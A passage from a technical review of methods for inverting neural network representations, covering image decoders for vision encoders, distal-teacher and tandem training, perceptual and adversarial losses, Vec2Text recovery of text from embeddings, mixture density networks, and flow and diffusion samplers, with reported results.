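| Swin, last stage | 0.0178 | 0.0291 | 17% | 46% |
| DETR, encoder | 0.0428 | 0.0460 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| DETR, second transformer | 0.0641 | 0.0937 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

A chain of inverses doesn't return the expected pre-image, even if each inverse is perfectly trained. Suppose that, given a deep representation, a number in an earlier layer is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and that a pixel equals a quarter of that number's square. The pixel is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its expected value is 0.5. The chain first averages the earlier number to 1 and then returns a pixel value of 0.25. The two values would agree if the second step were linear.

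From DETR's second transformer onwards, the chain had a higher pixel error than the average image would have had. Yet its pictures had stronger colours and more recognisable objects than those of the single inverse, which tended towards grey. Rathjens and colleagues consider the chain more useful for interpreting DETR and Swin because it mirrors each network's steps. But each inverse in the chain can add plausible content from its own prior. DETR detected almost nothing in either set of pictures.

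Rathjens and colleagues also extended the autoencoder control by training ViT and DETR for reconstruction and their usual tasks at the same time, varying the weight on each goal. More weight on reconstruction gave sharper pictures but worse classification and detection, so some of the blur again came from detail the networks had not learned to keep.

#### Colour and position

The AlexNet finding about colour holds for ViT but not for DETR. Rathjens and colleagues recoloured objects in photographs in six ways, much as in the apple experiment. ViT's reconstructions showed the new colours at every stage. In DETR, the new colours were visible after the convolutional network, faded in the encoder and had practically disappeared after the second transformer, where a green stop sign came out red. If this difference comes from the networks themselves, recolouring should affect ViT's performance more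 than DETR's. When the researchers recoloured whole photographs, ViT's accuracy fell, while DETR's performance did not change. This test uses no inverse, so an inverse's prior can't explain the result.

DETR's convolutional network seems to be a major reason for the difference. A DETR retrained as a classifier still replaced unusual colours and shapes with typical ones, so the detection task was not the main cause. Removing parts of the convolutional network made the reconstructions more faithful.

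ViT also preserves position. When Rathjens and colleagues replaced 20% of the tokens with noise, only the corresponding patches of the reconstruction were damaged, even if the noise had first passed through the whole encoder. DETR's reconstructions did not show which tokens were noise, because the network and its inverse filled the gaps with plausible content. In reconstructions from after DETR's second transformer, objects could even change pose, as with a horse that faced the other way.

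Allakhverdov and colleagues found that colour information is also present in the last layer of SigLIP2, an image encoder trained partly to match pictures with captions. Their decoder consists of four transformer blocks followed by layers that enlarge the grid, and they trained it on 115,000 photographs using squared error. Separately, they swapped red and blue in 1,024 photographs and fitted a matrix that turns the tokens of each original into those of its swapped version. When they multiplied the tokens of a new photograph by this matrix, the decoder produced the photograph with red and blue swapped. The decoder played no part in fitting the matrix, so the colour information must have been in the tokens.

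A second matrix, fitted to turn the tokens of greyscale photographs into those of colour photographs, added believable colours to skin, grass and sky. As with HOG, these colours came from typical examples, but here the matrix, not the decoder, supplied them.

Allakhverdov and colleagues also obtained better reconstructions from SigLIP2 than from the older SigLIP, which was trained only to match pictures with captions. They attribute the improvement to SigLIP2's extra training in writing captions and filling in hidden parts of images. However, the two encoders were trained on different subsets of the same data, which could also explain the difference. The researchers scored each reconstruction by comparing its CLIP or SigLIP2 representation with that of the original image, which could miss differences that these representations don't capture.

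#### Detail in the last layer

Much of the recent work on decoders for frozen encoders aims to generate images. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for the last layers of three widely used encoders, DINOv2, SigLIP2 and MAE. Their loss combines absolute pixel error with perceptual and adversarial losses, so the decoder does not just return an average. They measured reconstruction FID, which compares the statistics of all the reconstructions with those of all the originals (lower is better). It was 0.49 for DINOv2, 0.53 for SigLIP2 and 0.16 for MAE, against 0.62 for SD-VAE, a standard image autoencoder. A larger decoder improved the DINOv2 result from 0.58 to 0.49. Zheng and colleagues conclude that frozen encoders keep enough low-level detail for good reconstructions.

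FID doesn't measure whether each reconstruction matches its own original. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) reports that a decoder for the last layer of DINOv2 changed the colour of a hat and reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of only 18.09 decibels. PSNR expresses squared error on a logarithmic scale, and higher is better. With pixel values from 0 to 1, 18 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 0.13, and 30 decibels to about 0.03.

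Three 2026 papers measured the PSNR of reconstructions from DINOv3-L, a newer encoder with 24 layers. They are *Generation as Reverse Encoding*, *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues) and *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space*.

| Source | Last layer | With earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 18.93 dB | 27.03 dB (sum of the last 23 layers) |
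| *Generation as Reverse Encoding* | 19.87 dB | 30.25 dB (through a shallow layer) |
| *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* | 28.09 dB | 40.95 dB (first layer) |

The values in the bottom row are much higher because that decoder trained only on the few images it then had to restore, so it could memorise them. They don't show how well a decoder would restore new photographs from these layers. Still, all three comparisons show the same decline towards the last layer, as in AlexNet. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports this decline in SigLIP2 too.

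As detail declines, the class becomes easier to extract. In the third paper's tests, a linear classifier's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 6.5% with first-layer features to 83.6% with last-layer features. But the same features can hold both kinds of information. Singh and colleagues' sum of 23 layers gave much better reconstructions than the last layer alone, with almost the same classification accuracy (85.2% against 85.4%).

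The last layer also retains much more than the image's class. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* used a linear map to predict the tokens of a shallow DINOv3-L layer from those of the last layer. The map explained 57.4% of the variance in the shallow layer's tokens, whereas the class alone explained 4.2%.

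## Training an inverse to return one valid input

An inverse can aim to return the original image, so that f(Φ(x)) ≈ x, or any image with the right representation, so that Φ(f(φ)) ≈ φ. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* makes this distinction, and assigns the squared-error decoder to the first goal and Mahendran and Vedaldi's gradient method to the second. When many images share a representation, no inverse can reliably return the original, and squared error leads to their average. The second goal is still achievable, because any of those images would do. Researchers have pursued it by changing what the training loss compares, or by repeatedly correcting a first guess.

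### Scoring the output after re-encoding it

Jordan and Rumelhart's distal teacher (1992) does not compare the inverse's output with the original input. It passes the output through the forward system and compares the result with the target:

loss = ‖Φ(f(φ)) − φ‖²

This is the squared re-encoding error. The word "distal" comes from robotics, where the task concerns the hand at the far end of a robot arm but the controller sets the joint angles.

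The maximum unit from the V-shaped example outputs x₁ + |x₂| wherever that sum is positive. Suppose that (0, 2) and (0, −2) are the only training inputs that produce an output of 2, that they are equally common, and that the inverse returns (0, c) for a target of 2.

| c | Expected squared error against the original | Squared re-encoding error |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
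| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |

An inverse that always returns (0, 2) has a squared error of 16 whenever the original input was (0, −2). Because of this penalty for choosing one branch, the invalid point midway between the two branches has the lowest average squared error. The re-encoding error doesn't compare the output with the original input, so it has no such penalty. It is zero on both branches and peaks between them, which pushes the output away from the average.

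The loss is also zero at every other point of the V, including (−8, 10), and the starting weights determine which point training reaches. If gradient descent moves the two output values directly, it goes from (0, 0.1) to (0.95, 1.05) and from (0, −0.1) to (0.95, −1.05). Both endpoints re-encode to 2, but neither is close to a training input. An image network has far more directions in which the output can change without changing the loss, and most of them lead to images that look like noise.

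A second term in the loss can narrow the choice. Vijayakumar's *Learning with Distal Teachers* adds γ‖f(φ)‖², which favours small outputs. In the example, this leaves two candidates, close to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The term also reduces accuracy somewhat. With γ = 0.1, the output shrinks to about (0.95, 0.95), which re-encodes to 1.90 instead of 2. Preferring small values is sensible for joint movements but describes photographs poorly.

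### Where the derivatives come from

To adjust a weight w of the inverse, the training algorithm needs

∂loss/∂w = −2 (∂x/∂w)ᵀ (∂Φ/∂x)ᵀ (φ − Φ(x)), with x = f(φ)

The last factor is the error in the representation. The middle factor converts that error into changes to the input, and the first factor converts those changes into a change to the weight. The middle factor is the derivative of the system being inverted, so this training isn't possible with queries alone.

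If the system's formula is known, software can differentiate it. Von Oehsen, Fabisch and colleagues (2020) argue in *Comparison of Distal Teacher Learning with Numerical and Analytical Methods* that distal teaching is good enough for robot arms in that case. If the formula is unknown, one can train a substitute, called a forward model, to predict the system's output from its input, and backpropagate through the substitute. Jordan and Jacobs describe this procedure in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*.

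The substitute needn't be exact if the real system is still available during training. Suppose the system computes y = x and the substitute computes x + 0.1. If the loss compares the target with the substitute's prediction, the inverse learns to return the target minus 0.1 instead of the target itself. If the algorithm measures the error on the real system and takes only the slope from the substitute, the inverse learns to return the target, because the substitute's slope is correct. Vijayakumar lists both ways of measuring the error as usable. The second requires one query to the real system for every training step.

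However, a model can predict well and still have poor derivatives. Jordan and Jacobs trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, using a forward model that predicted failure from the current state and the controller's action. Because the controller computed the action from the state, the model could have predicted well with arbitrary weights on the action, which would have made its derivatives meaningless. Backpropagation tended to find useful weights anyway, and a higher learning rate for the action's connections helped. The controller learned to balance the pole in 18 of 20 runs. Photographs pose the same risk, because neighbouring pixels are so similar that a substitute could rely on either one and predict equally well.

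Local binary patterns pose another difficulty, because a substitute that reproduced their jumps perfectly would have the same useless derivatives. To help, the substitute must be smoother than the original, which makes it slightly inaccurate.

### Tandem networks and the substitute's mistakes

Engineers who use neural networks for design call this arrangement a tandem network. They train the forward model first, freeze it, and then train the inverse in front of it. In *Autoinverse* (2022), Ansari, Seidel and colleagues measured how far the result can be trusted, using a simulated robot arm with a sliding base and three joints. They trained the forward model on 10,000 random postures, then asked for postures that reach 1,000 target positions. The table compares the error calculated with the forward model to the error calculated with the arm's actual equations.

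| Method | Error on the forward model | Error on the actual arm |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem network | 0.0000086 | 0.0044 |
| Tandem network with uncertainty penalty | 0.0000071 | 0.000040 |
| Gradient descent on the posture | 0.00000002 | 0.00032 |
| Gradient descent with uncertainty penalty | 0.0000009 | 0.0000032 |
| Best possible posture for the forward model | 0 | 0.0016 |

The ordinary tandem network's actual error was about 500 times the error the forward model predicted. Even postures for which the forward model predicted no error missed the target on the actual arm. Minimising the error on a substitute for the real system favours inputs where the substitute's mistakes make the match look good, and nothing in the loss penalises this.

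The uncertainty penalty addresses the problem by replacing the single forward model with an ensemble of networks. Each network predicts an output and the variance of its own error. The loss becomes

loss = ‖μ(f(φ)) − φ‖² + αA + βE

Here μ is the ensemble's average prediction, A is the average of the predicted variances, and E is the variance between the networks' predictions. A is high where the training data are noisy, and E is high where they are too sparse for the networks to agree. The penalty cut the tandem network's actual error by a factor of about 100. One drawback is that α and β have to be tuned. To make the comparison fair, Ansari and colleagues made five attempts with the ordinary tandem network and kept the best.

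The penalty also steers the solution towards inputs like those in the training data. In a simulated printer with eight inks, Ansari and colleagues removed much of the data on light cyan. The gradient-descent version, which had used high densities of this ink 437 times with the full data, then did not use them at all. Its error did not rise, because other ink combinations gave the same colours. This is a drawback for someone studying invariance, because the method can leave out valid pre-images that resemble few of the training examples.

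### Comparing images by their features

For photographs, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* keeps the original image in the loss but changes how the comparison works. The total is a weighted sum of three terms:

- feature loss = Σᵢ ‖C(f(φᵢ)) − C(xᵢ)‖²
- adversarial loss = −Σᵢ log D(f(φᵢ))
- image loss = Σᵢ ‖f(φᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

C is the comparator, a network that computes features of both images. D is the discriminator, which outputs the probability that an image is a real photograph. The discriminator trains at the same time as the decoder, on photographs and reconstructions. When Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted AlexNet, they also gave the discriminator the features φ.

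In the strip of eight pixels, the edge is equally likely to start at pixel 3, 4, 5 or 6. If the comparator outputs only the largest difference between neighbouring pixels, its output is 1 for all four sharp strips and 0.25 for their average, the ramp. The feature loss is therefore zero for any sharp strip and 0.56 for the ramp. With a comparator that tolerates small shifts, averaging over the possible positions no longer lowers the loss. Real comparators tolerate shifts only approximately, and training with squared error still averages any features they do distinguish.

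The alternating strip 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 also has a largest difference of 1, so the feature loss does not penalise it. A discriminator trained on the four real strips would learn to reject it. The image loss then favours an edge at pixel 4 or 5 over one at 3 or 6, but its weight must be low enough, or the ramp will again have the lowest total loss.

Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the terms one at a time when inverting AlexNet's FC6, with results much like those in the example:

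| Loss | Reconstructions |
|---|---|
| Image loss only | Over-smoothed |
| Image and adversarial loss | Sharp, but not of the objects in the original |
| Feature and image loss | Very noisy |
| Feature and adversarial loss | Good, with artefacts at the borders; training less stable |
| All three | Best |

These are judgements of example pictures, not measurements. The second row matters most when judging a reconstruction. Any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry prediction satisfies both losses, so sharpness alone is not evidence that an object was in the photograph.

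*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) gives good evidence for comparing deep features rather than pixels. It tested similarity measures against human judgements, and features from several networks matched those judgements much better than pixel measures did.

But a comparator has its own invariances. In a related test with autoencoders, using AlexNet as the comparator tended to corrupt fine details such as petals and sails, perhaps because AlexNet's first layer moves across the image in steps of four pixels. Another comparator, trained to ignore colour changes, did not preserve exact colours. The image loss and the discriminator have to determine whatever the comparator is insensitive to.

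The method requires derivatives of the comparator and the discriminator, but not of the inverted system. The main experiments still used some of the inverted system's derivatives, because the comparator was CONV5 of AlexNet, the network being inverted. VideoNet, a network with the same architecture trained on unlabelled videos, is therefore the better test of what someone without access to AlexNet's derivatives could do. With VideoNet as comparator, the re-encoding error at FC6 was 57% of the average distance between two test images' features, compared with 48% for the AlexNet comparator and 79% for the image loss alone. Gradient descent on the image achieved 19%.

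### Why a sharp picture may contain invented detail

In the strip example, training with the full loss produces an edge at pixel 4 or 5. The true edge is at one of those two pixels half the time, and at the exact pixel shown only a quarter of the time. The representation determined that there was an edge, but its drawn position came from the training losses. The ramp at least shows which pixels are uncertain.

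The same applies to photographs. The discriminator will detect a reconstruction if its grass has no blades or its fur has no hairs, so the decoder draws these details whether or not their positions can be recovered from the representation. This is one reason its pixel error is higher than the squared-error decoder's.

As another check, Dosovitskiy and Brox computed the features of a reconstruction and decoded them again, repeating this up to 20 times. The pictures hardly changed, while those from a decoder trained with squared error quickly drifted away from the original. Dosovitskiy and Brox take this stability as a sign that the reconstructions preserve the important features. It is weaker evidence that the details are correct, because an edge the decoder invented has the same kind of features as a real one, so the decoder could draw it again each time.

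### Correcting the guess in rounds

With text, one can count exactly how often an inverse is right. A text embedding is a single list of numbers representing a whole passage, and search systems use it to find passages with similar meanings. Many companies store embeddings in outside databases but keep the text private. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) used a method called Vec2Text to test how private the text remains.

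The base model is a transformer that writes a text from an embedding e, one token at a time. It is trained to minimise −log p(x | e), where p(x | e) is the probability it gives to the original text x. This avoids the blur of squared error, because the model assigns probabilities to whole tokens and picks one, so it cannot return an average of two words. But a sequence of likely tokens can still be the wrong text.

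A second model, the corrector, improves the guess:

1. The embedder computes the embedding ê of the current guess.
2. The corrector receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the tokens of the guess. Small networks first convert each of the three vectors into 16 token-like inputs.
3. The corrector writes a new text, and the process starts again.

The corrector is trained with the loss −log p(x | e, x⁽⁰⁾, ê⁽⁰⁾), where x is the original text, e is its embedding, x⁽⁰⁾ is the base model's guess, and ê⁽⁰⁾ is the guess's embedding. It learns to recover the original from this first guess in one step, but applying it repeatedly works much better. The strongest version also uses beam search, which keeps several candidate texts, generates several corrections of each, and retains those whose embeddings are closest to e. All of this requires querying the embedder but not differentiating it.

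Morris and colleagues inverted GTR-base, a public embedder, and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The table gives the share of texts they recovered exactly.

| Embedder and texts | Average length | Base model | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| ada-002, web passages | 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| ada-002, web passages | 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

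Extra queries alone don't explain the improvement. Generating many texts from the base model and choosing the one with the closest embedding recovered only 1% of the Wikipedia texts. In a separate comparison without beam search, a corrector that saw the embeddings of its guesses reached 52.0%, compared with 4.2% for one that didn't see them. The starting text made little difference. After 20 rounds, starting from random tokens gave 50.0%, compared with 51.6% when starting from the base model.

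The feedback contains no new information about the original text. The base model computes its guess from e, and the embedder computes ê from the guess, so an ideal decoder could do equally well with e alone. The corrector's success means the embedding already contained the text and the base model failed to extract it. For the same reason, repeated correction would not remove the blur in images. A corrector that minimised squared pixel error would still do best by returning the average.

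Vec2Text did much worse on longer texts. It recovered 66% of questions from the website Quora exactly, and these average 16 tokens. On news articles cut to 128 tokens, it scored only 51.5 out of 100 for matching individual tokens. Yet the average cosine similarity between the target embedding and the embedding of the reconstruction was at least 0.95 on every dataset (1 means the same direction), so a close embedding does not guarantee the right words. In one example, a biography of a German painter, the second attempt was fluent and had a similarity of 0.99, but it gave the wrong birthday and birthplace. The next round corrected both.

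Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names in medical notes but only 26% of the notes exactly. The names were invented replacements for those of real patients.

### Later results on text embeddings

Vec2Text needs a new pair of models for every embedder. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, 2025) removed that requirement with ZSinvert, a search method that works on any embedder and makes fewer queries. They claim only that it recovers the key meaning of a text.

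Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on newer commercial embedders and tested it on five categories of text, with 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each. They used only five rounds and no beam search, and ignored capitalisation when counting matches.

| Texts | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
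| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

These numbers are not evidence that inversion has become harder since 2023, because the texts and the search effort differ. They also don't separate the embedding's contribution from the language model's prior training. Many health questions follow a set pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease. The embedding would have to supply the disease, but the model could fill in the rest without it. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the obvious control of testing the model with no embedding or a mismatched one.

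Rounds of correction depend on accurate feedback. When Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in GTR-base's embeddings, search quality fell by about 2%, but the overlap between reconstructed and original texts fell to 13% of its former level. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) explains why. If the target embedding e and the guess's embedding ê both carry independent noise, ε₁ and ε₂, the corrector receives the difference (e − ê) + (ε₁ − ε₂). For 768 numbers, the noise part has an expected squared length of 2 × 768 × 0.01², or about 0.15, whereas two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 have a squared distance of only 0.02. When the guess is nearly right, the noise is therefore much larger than the difference the corrector needs to detect. Morris and colleagues had not trained their corrector on noisy embeddings, and they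 note that doing so might make added noise a weaker defence.

### Comparing the three changes

| Change | Gradients through the inverted system | Re-encoding error | What the user sees of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding loss | Needed in training, from the system or a substitute | Training minimises it directly | Nothing: one input, which may look unnatural |
| Feature and adversarial loss | Not needed with a separate comparator | Often large | Nothing: one natural-looking picture |
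| Rounds of correction | Not needed, but every round needs queries | Known after every round | Nothing beyond the remaining distance |

None of these methods guarantees a small re-encoding error for a new target. Training on the re-encoding loss comes closest, but only for targets like those in training, and if the loss is computed with a substitute encoder, the true error can be far larger than the measured one. Vec2Text with beam search accepts a new text only if its embedding is closer to the target, so the error can't grow, but it can stop falling before it is small.

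The adversarial loss hides uncertainty most effectively, because training removes the signs that a viewer could notice. Re-encoding the picture doesn't reveal the uncertainty either. If a representation leaves four positions for an edge equally possible, a picture with the edge in any of them re-encodes to exactly the same representation, even though three of the positions are wrong.

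## Sampling many inputs for one representation

Several different pictures for the same representation can show what it leaves open, which a single sharp picture cannot. A sampler produces them by learning p(x | φ), the probability of each input x given the representation φ, and drawing inputs at random from this distribution. If a dog faces left in every draw but its collar changes colour, the representation probably fixes the direction but not the colour. The paired dictionary could also return several pictures, but they were chosen to differ, whereas draws from an accurate sampler show how common each alternative is.

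### Mixture density networks

Bishop used his curve and robot-arm examples to argue for a different kind of output. An ordinary network outputs one number for each value it predicts. His mixture density network outputs the parameters of several Gaussian distributions and adds them up:

p(x | φ) = Σᵢ αᵢ(φ) N(x; μᵢ(φ), σᵢ(φ)²)

Component i has a centre μᵢ, a width σᵢ and a weight αᵢ, and the network computes all three from φ. A softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability density that the network assigns to the true input:

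loss = −ln Σᵢ αᵢ(φ) N(x; μᵢ(φ), σᵢ(φ)²)

With a single component of fixed width, this loss is squared error apart from constants. With several components, the loss is low if any one of them is close to the true input, so the others can cover the alternatives. In the V-shaped example, the second input value is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The best single Gaussian has its centre at 0 and a width of 2, and its average loss is 2.11. Two equally weighted components at 2 and −2, each with a width of 0.1, reduce the average loss to −0.69.

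Bishop gave his network three mixture components for the curve that ordinary regression had fitted poorly. Where the inverse has one solution, one component received nearly all the weight. In the middle of the curve, where the inverse has three solutions, the weights were comparable and the predicted density had three peaks. Five components gave almost the same result as three, so a few extra components seem to do little harm. Always choosing the centre of the component with the largest weight gave a curve that jumps from one branch to another but stays well inside the data.

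For the two-segment arm, he trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random postures and tested them on another 1,000. The best least-squares network missed the target positions by 0.0578 units (root mean square), with the largest errors where the elbow can bend either way. A mixture density network with two components missed by 0.0053, and its errors stayed small in that region. Least squares estimates the mean output for each input, which the mixture also provides as Σᵢ αᵢμᵢ.

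When the solutions are few and well separated, a method can also list them without modelling a distribution. Wetzel trains a network to predict the difference between two nearby inputs from their outputs and one of the inputs. To invert a new output, his algorithm starts from training examples with similar outputs, called anchors, and uses the predicted difference to correct each anchor's input. For x³ − x = 0.1, anchors near −1, 0 and 1 should lead to the three solutions −0.95, −0.10 and 1.05. The algorithm then ranks the candidates by re-encoding error. The result is repeatable, which Wetzel considers an advantage over sampling, but it does not give the probability of each solution.

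### Why mixtures don't scale to photographs

A mixture density network with m components needs (c + 2)m outputs to predict c values. For AlexNet's 154,587 input values, three components need 463,767 outputs, which is feasible, but the number of components grows exponentially with the number of independent edges. The eight-pixel strip needs four components, one for each position of its edge. An AlexNet input with ten such edges, positioned independently, needs 4¹⁰, or about a million, components and therefore about 160 billion outputs.

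The components also describe photographs badly. Bishop's formula treats the pixels within each component as independent, so a random draw from one is its centre image covered in speckle. Describing how the pixels vary together would take about 12 billion numbers per component. Bishop's method works for a robot arm because neither problem is serious with only two angles.

### A separate variable for what the representation dropped

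Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, made the problem smaller before modelling it. They trained an autoencoder that compresses a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels into a code z of 128 numbers. A second network, t, then converts the code into another list of 128 numbers, v, in a way that depends on the representation φ:

v = t(z | φ) and z = t⁻¹(v | φ)

For each φ, the conversion is exactly invertible. Training adjusts t so that v follows a standard Gaussian distribution whatever φ is. Because v is then independent of φ, it contains only the information in the code that the representation lacks. To sample, one draws v at random, computes z from v and φ, and decodes z into a picture.

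The loss for each photograph, apart from a constant, is

½‖t(z | φ)‖² − log |det ∂t/∂z|

The first term pulls v towards zero. On its own it would lead the network to shrink every code to zero, and the second term penalises this shrinking. Suppose that z is a single number and t(z) = (z − m)/s. The average loss is then

(variance of z + (mean of z − m)²) / 2s² + ln s

which is lowest when m is the mean of z and s is its standard deviation. If the codes that share a representation have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the trained network computes z = 3 + 2v, and the draws differ a lot. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, it computes z = 3 + 0.1v, and all draws give nearly the same picture.

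Real codes need more flexible conversions, which Rombach and colleagues built from 20 blocks. The main layer in each block splits its input into halves a and b and computes

a′ = a · s₁(b, φ) + r₁(b, φ)
b′ = b · s₂(a′, φ) + r₂(a′, φ)

Given a′ and b′, one can recover b from the second line and then a from the first. The functions s and r can be ordinary networks, because recovering a and b does not require inverting them. Training requires photographs and their representations but no derivatives of the network under study. The autoencoder needs training only once per collection of photographs, so comparisons between layers use the same decoder.

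#### What the samples showed

Rombach and colleagues first tested the method on AlexNet, comparing it with a decoder that returns one picture per representation and was trained on the same animal photographs with perceptual and adversarial losses. The sampler's FID (lower is better) was 23.6 against the decoder's 25.2 for CONV5, 26.4 against 36.1 for FC8, and 27.4 against 352.6 for the class probabilities after the softmax. Class probabilities specify almost nothing else about a picture, so the decoder, which has no source of variation, had little information to draw on, while the sampler filled in the rest from v. Here too, FID doesn't show whether a sample matches its representation.

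They then studied FaceNet, a face-recognition network that places photographs of the same person close together. They drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several layers. The variance among the samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more in the deeper layers, as it should in a network meant to recognise a person from any angle, but glasses remained visible at every layer. In a separate test, they edited single attributes in photographs and ran FaceNet on the results. Changes to glasses and gender moved its output the most, which supports their conclusion that FaceNet treats glasses as part of a person's identity.

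Samples can also show when a network learns to ignore a property of its input. Rombach and colleagues trained a small classifier on randomly coloured handwritten digits and saved it at 20 points during training. They measured how much of the variance in each property of the samples came from the representation.

| Property of the sample | After 4,000 steps | After 36,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 2.57% | 36.08% |
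| Background colour | 38.44% | 2.76% |

Early in training, samples from one representation showed different digits on the same background, and later they mostly showed the same digit on different backgrounds. The classifier had discarded most of the background colour before its last step, although it could have kept the colour until then and ignored it there.

Another experiment tested whether ImageNet classifiers rely on texture rather than shape. For a standard ResNet-50, patches of pure texture produced samples of the corresponding object, while photographs with altered textures produced unrecognisable samples. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures relied on shape instead, and even simple sketches produced samples of the right object.

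Because v is separate, one can also hold it fixed and change only the representation. Rombach and colleagues altered a photograph of a Siamese cat almost invisibly, so that a ResNet-101 classified it as a mountain lion. They computed v from the original photograph and combined it with the altered photograph's representation at several layers. The decoded picture gradually became more like a mountain lion at deeper layers. If they had drawn a new random v each time, part of the change could have been due to chance.

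### Diffusion decoders

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. During training, the network learns to predict Gaussian noise of varying strength that has been added to photographs. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, also gave the network a representation, so that it learned to recover photographs with that representation. Different starting noise then leads to different pictures for the same representation.

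The loss is the squared error of the predicted noise, so one might expect an average again. Each step does compute one, but it is an average over the photographs that fit both the representation and the current noisy image. In the eight-pixel example, suppose that the noisy strip happens to have exactly the values of the strip that is bright from pixel 4. The best prediction of the clean strip depends on how much noise the network has to allow for:

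| Standard deviation of the noise | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With strong noise, the prediction is nearly the same ramp that a squared-error inverse returns. As the noise falls, the current image rules out the other positions, and the average becomes one sharp strip. The starting noise and any noise added along the way determine which strip.

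Nash and colleagues had earlier sampled images for a representation one pixel at a time. Bordes and colleagues note that such models mostly worked on images 32 pixels wide, whereas theirs produced images 256 pixels wide. Their decoder compresses the representation, usually 2,048 numbers, to 512 and uses these to adjust the normalisation layers of the diffusion network. They trained it on ImageNet without labels, and each type of representation needed its own decoder.

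#### Backbones, projectors and labels

Bordes and colleagues wanted to understand self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. Many of these learn to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph, such as crops and recoloured versions. The training loss applies to the output of a small extra network, the projector. After training, users normally discard the projector and keep the backbone, here a ResNet-50. Classifiers are about 10 percentage points more accurate when they use the backbone's features instead of the projector's.

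Samples from backbone features varied so little that even an animal's pose and size stayed the same, while samples from projector features varied far more and sometimes changed class. When Bordes and colleagues enlarged, recoloured or desaturated the input photograph, the backbone samples usually changed accordingly, although the network had been trained to ignore such changes. Vertical shifts had no visible effect. The projector had largely lost information about background colour and whether the photograph was in colour. But in Barlow Twins, a self-supervised network whose projector outputs 8,192 numbers, the backbone and projector gave similar samples.

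Samples for a ResNet-50 trained with labels fell between the two in variety. They kept the object but often changed its style and the background, both of which the self-supervised backbones preserved.

The decoder also helped explain a failed training run. A self-supervised network trained only with crops reached 95% accuracy on the training images but about 20% on new ones. Samples from its representation had the right colours and textures but the wrong shapes. The network had apparently learned to match crops of the same photograph by colour, which cropping preserves. Recolouring the crops would have made colour an unreliable cue.

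#### Do the samples match the representation?

Bordes and colleagues tested the match by encoding each sample and ranking ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs by how close their representations were to the sample's. A rank of 1 means the photograph that supplied the original representation was the closest. The mean reciprocal rank averages 1/rank, so a few very poor matches affect it less than they would affect the mean rank.

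| Encoder | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Trained with labels | 5.65 | 0.69 |

The first four encoders are self-supervised. The ranks show which photograph is closest but not how close it is, so Bordes and colleagues also compared distances for example photographs. With DINO and SimCLR, the samples were closer to the target than both the most similar ImageNet training photograph and altered copies of the original photograph.

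The ranks were worse for the network trained with labels, but they do not show whether its samples were any further from their targets. Bordes and colleagues point out that training with labels places photographs of one class close together, so a small error is enough to make another photograph the nearest. A self-supervised network spreads photographs out, so the same error might leave the rank at 1.

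### Decoders for newer encoders

Researchers have since connected representations to large pretrained diffusion models. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) used a small version of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They left its weights fixed and trained added layers that feed it a classifier's last feature map before pooling. For a ResNet-50, this map has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each. The text prompt was always the same request for a detailed, professional image. For comparison, they trained versions that received only the map's average over all positions, copied to every position.

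They encoded 10,000 samples and measured the cosine similarity between each new feature map and the original, taking the median over positions. They also checked whether the classifier's top prediction for the original was still its top prediction, or at least in its top five.

| Classifier and input to the sampler | Cosine similarity | Same first choice | Among first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, full map | 0.40 | 63% | 87% |
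| ConvNeXt, full map | 0.61 | 76% | 94% |
| SwinV2, full map | 0.57 | 81% | 95% |
| ResNet-50, average | 0.09 | 22% | 47% |
| ConvNeXt, average | 0.18 | 18% | 42% |
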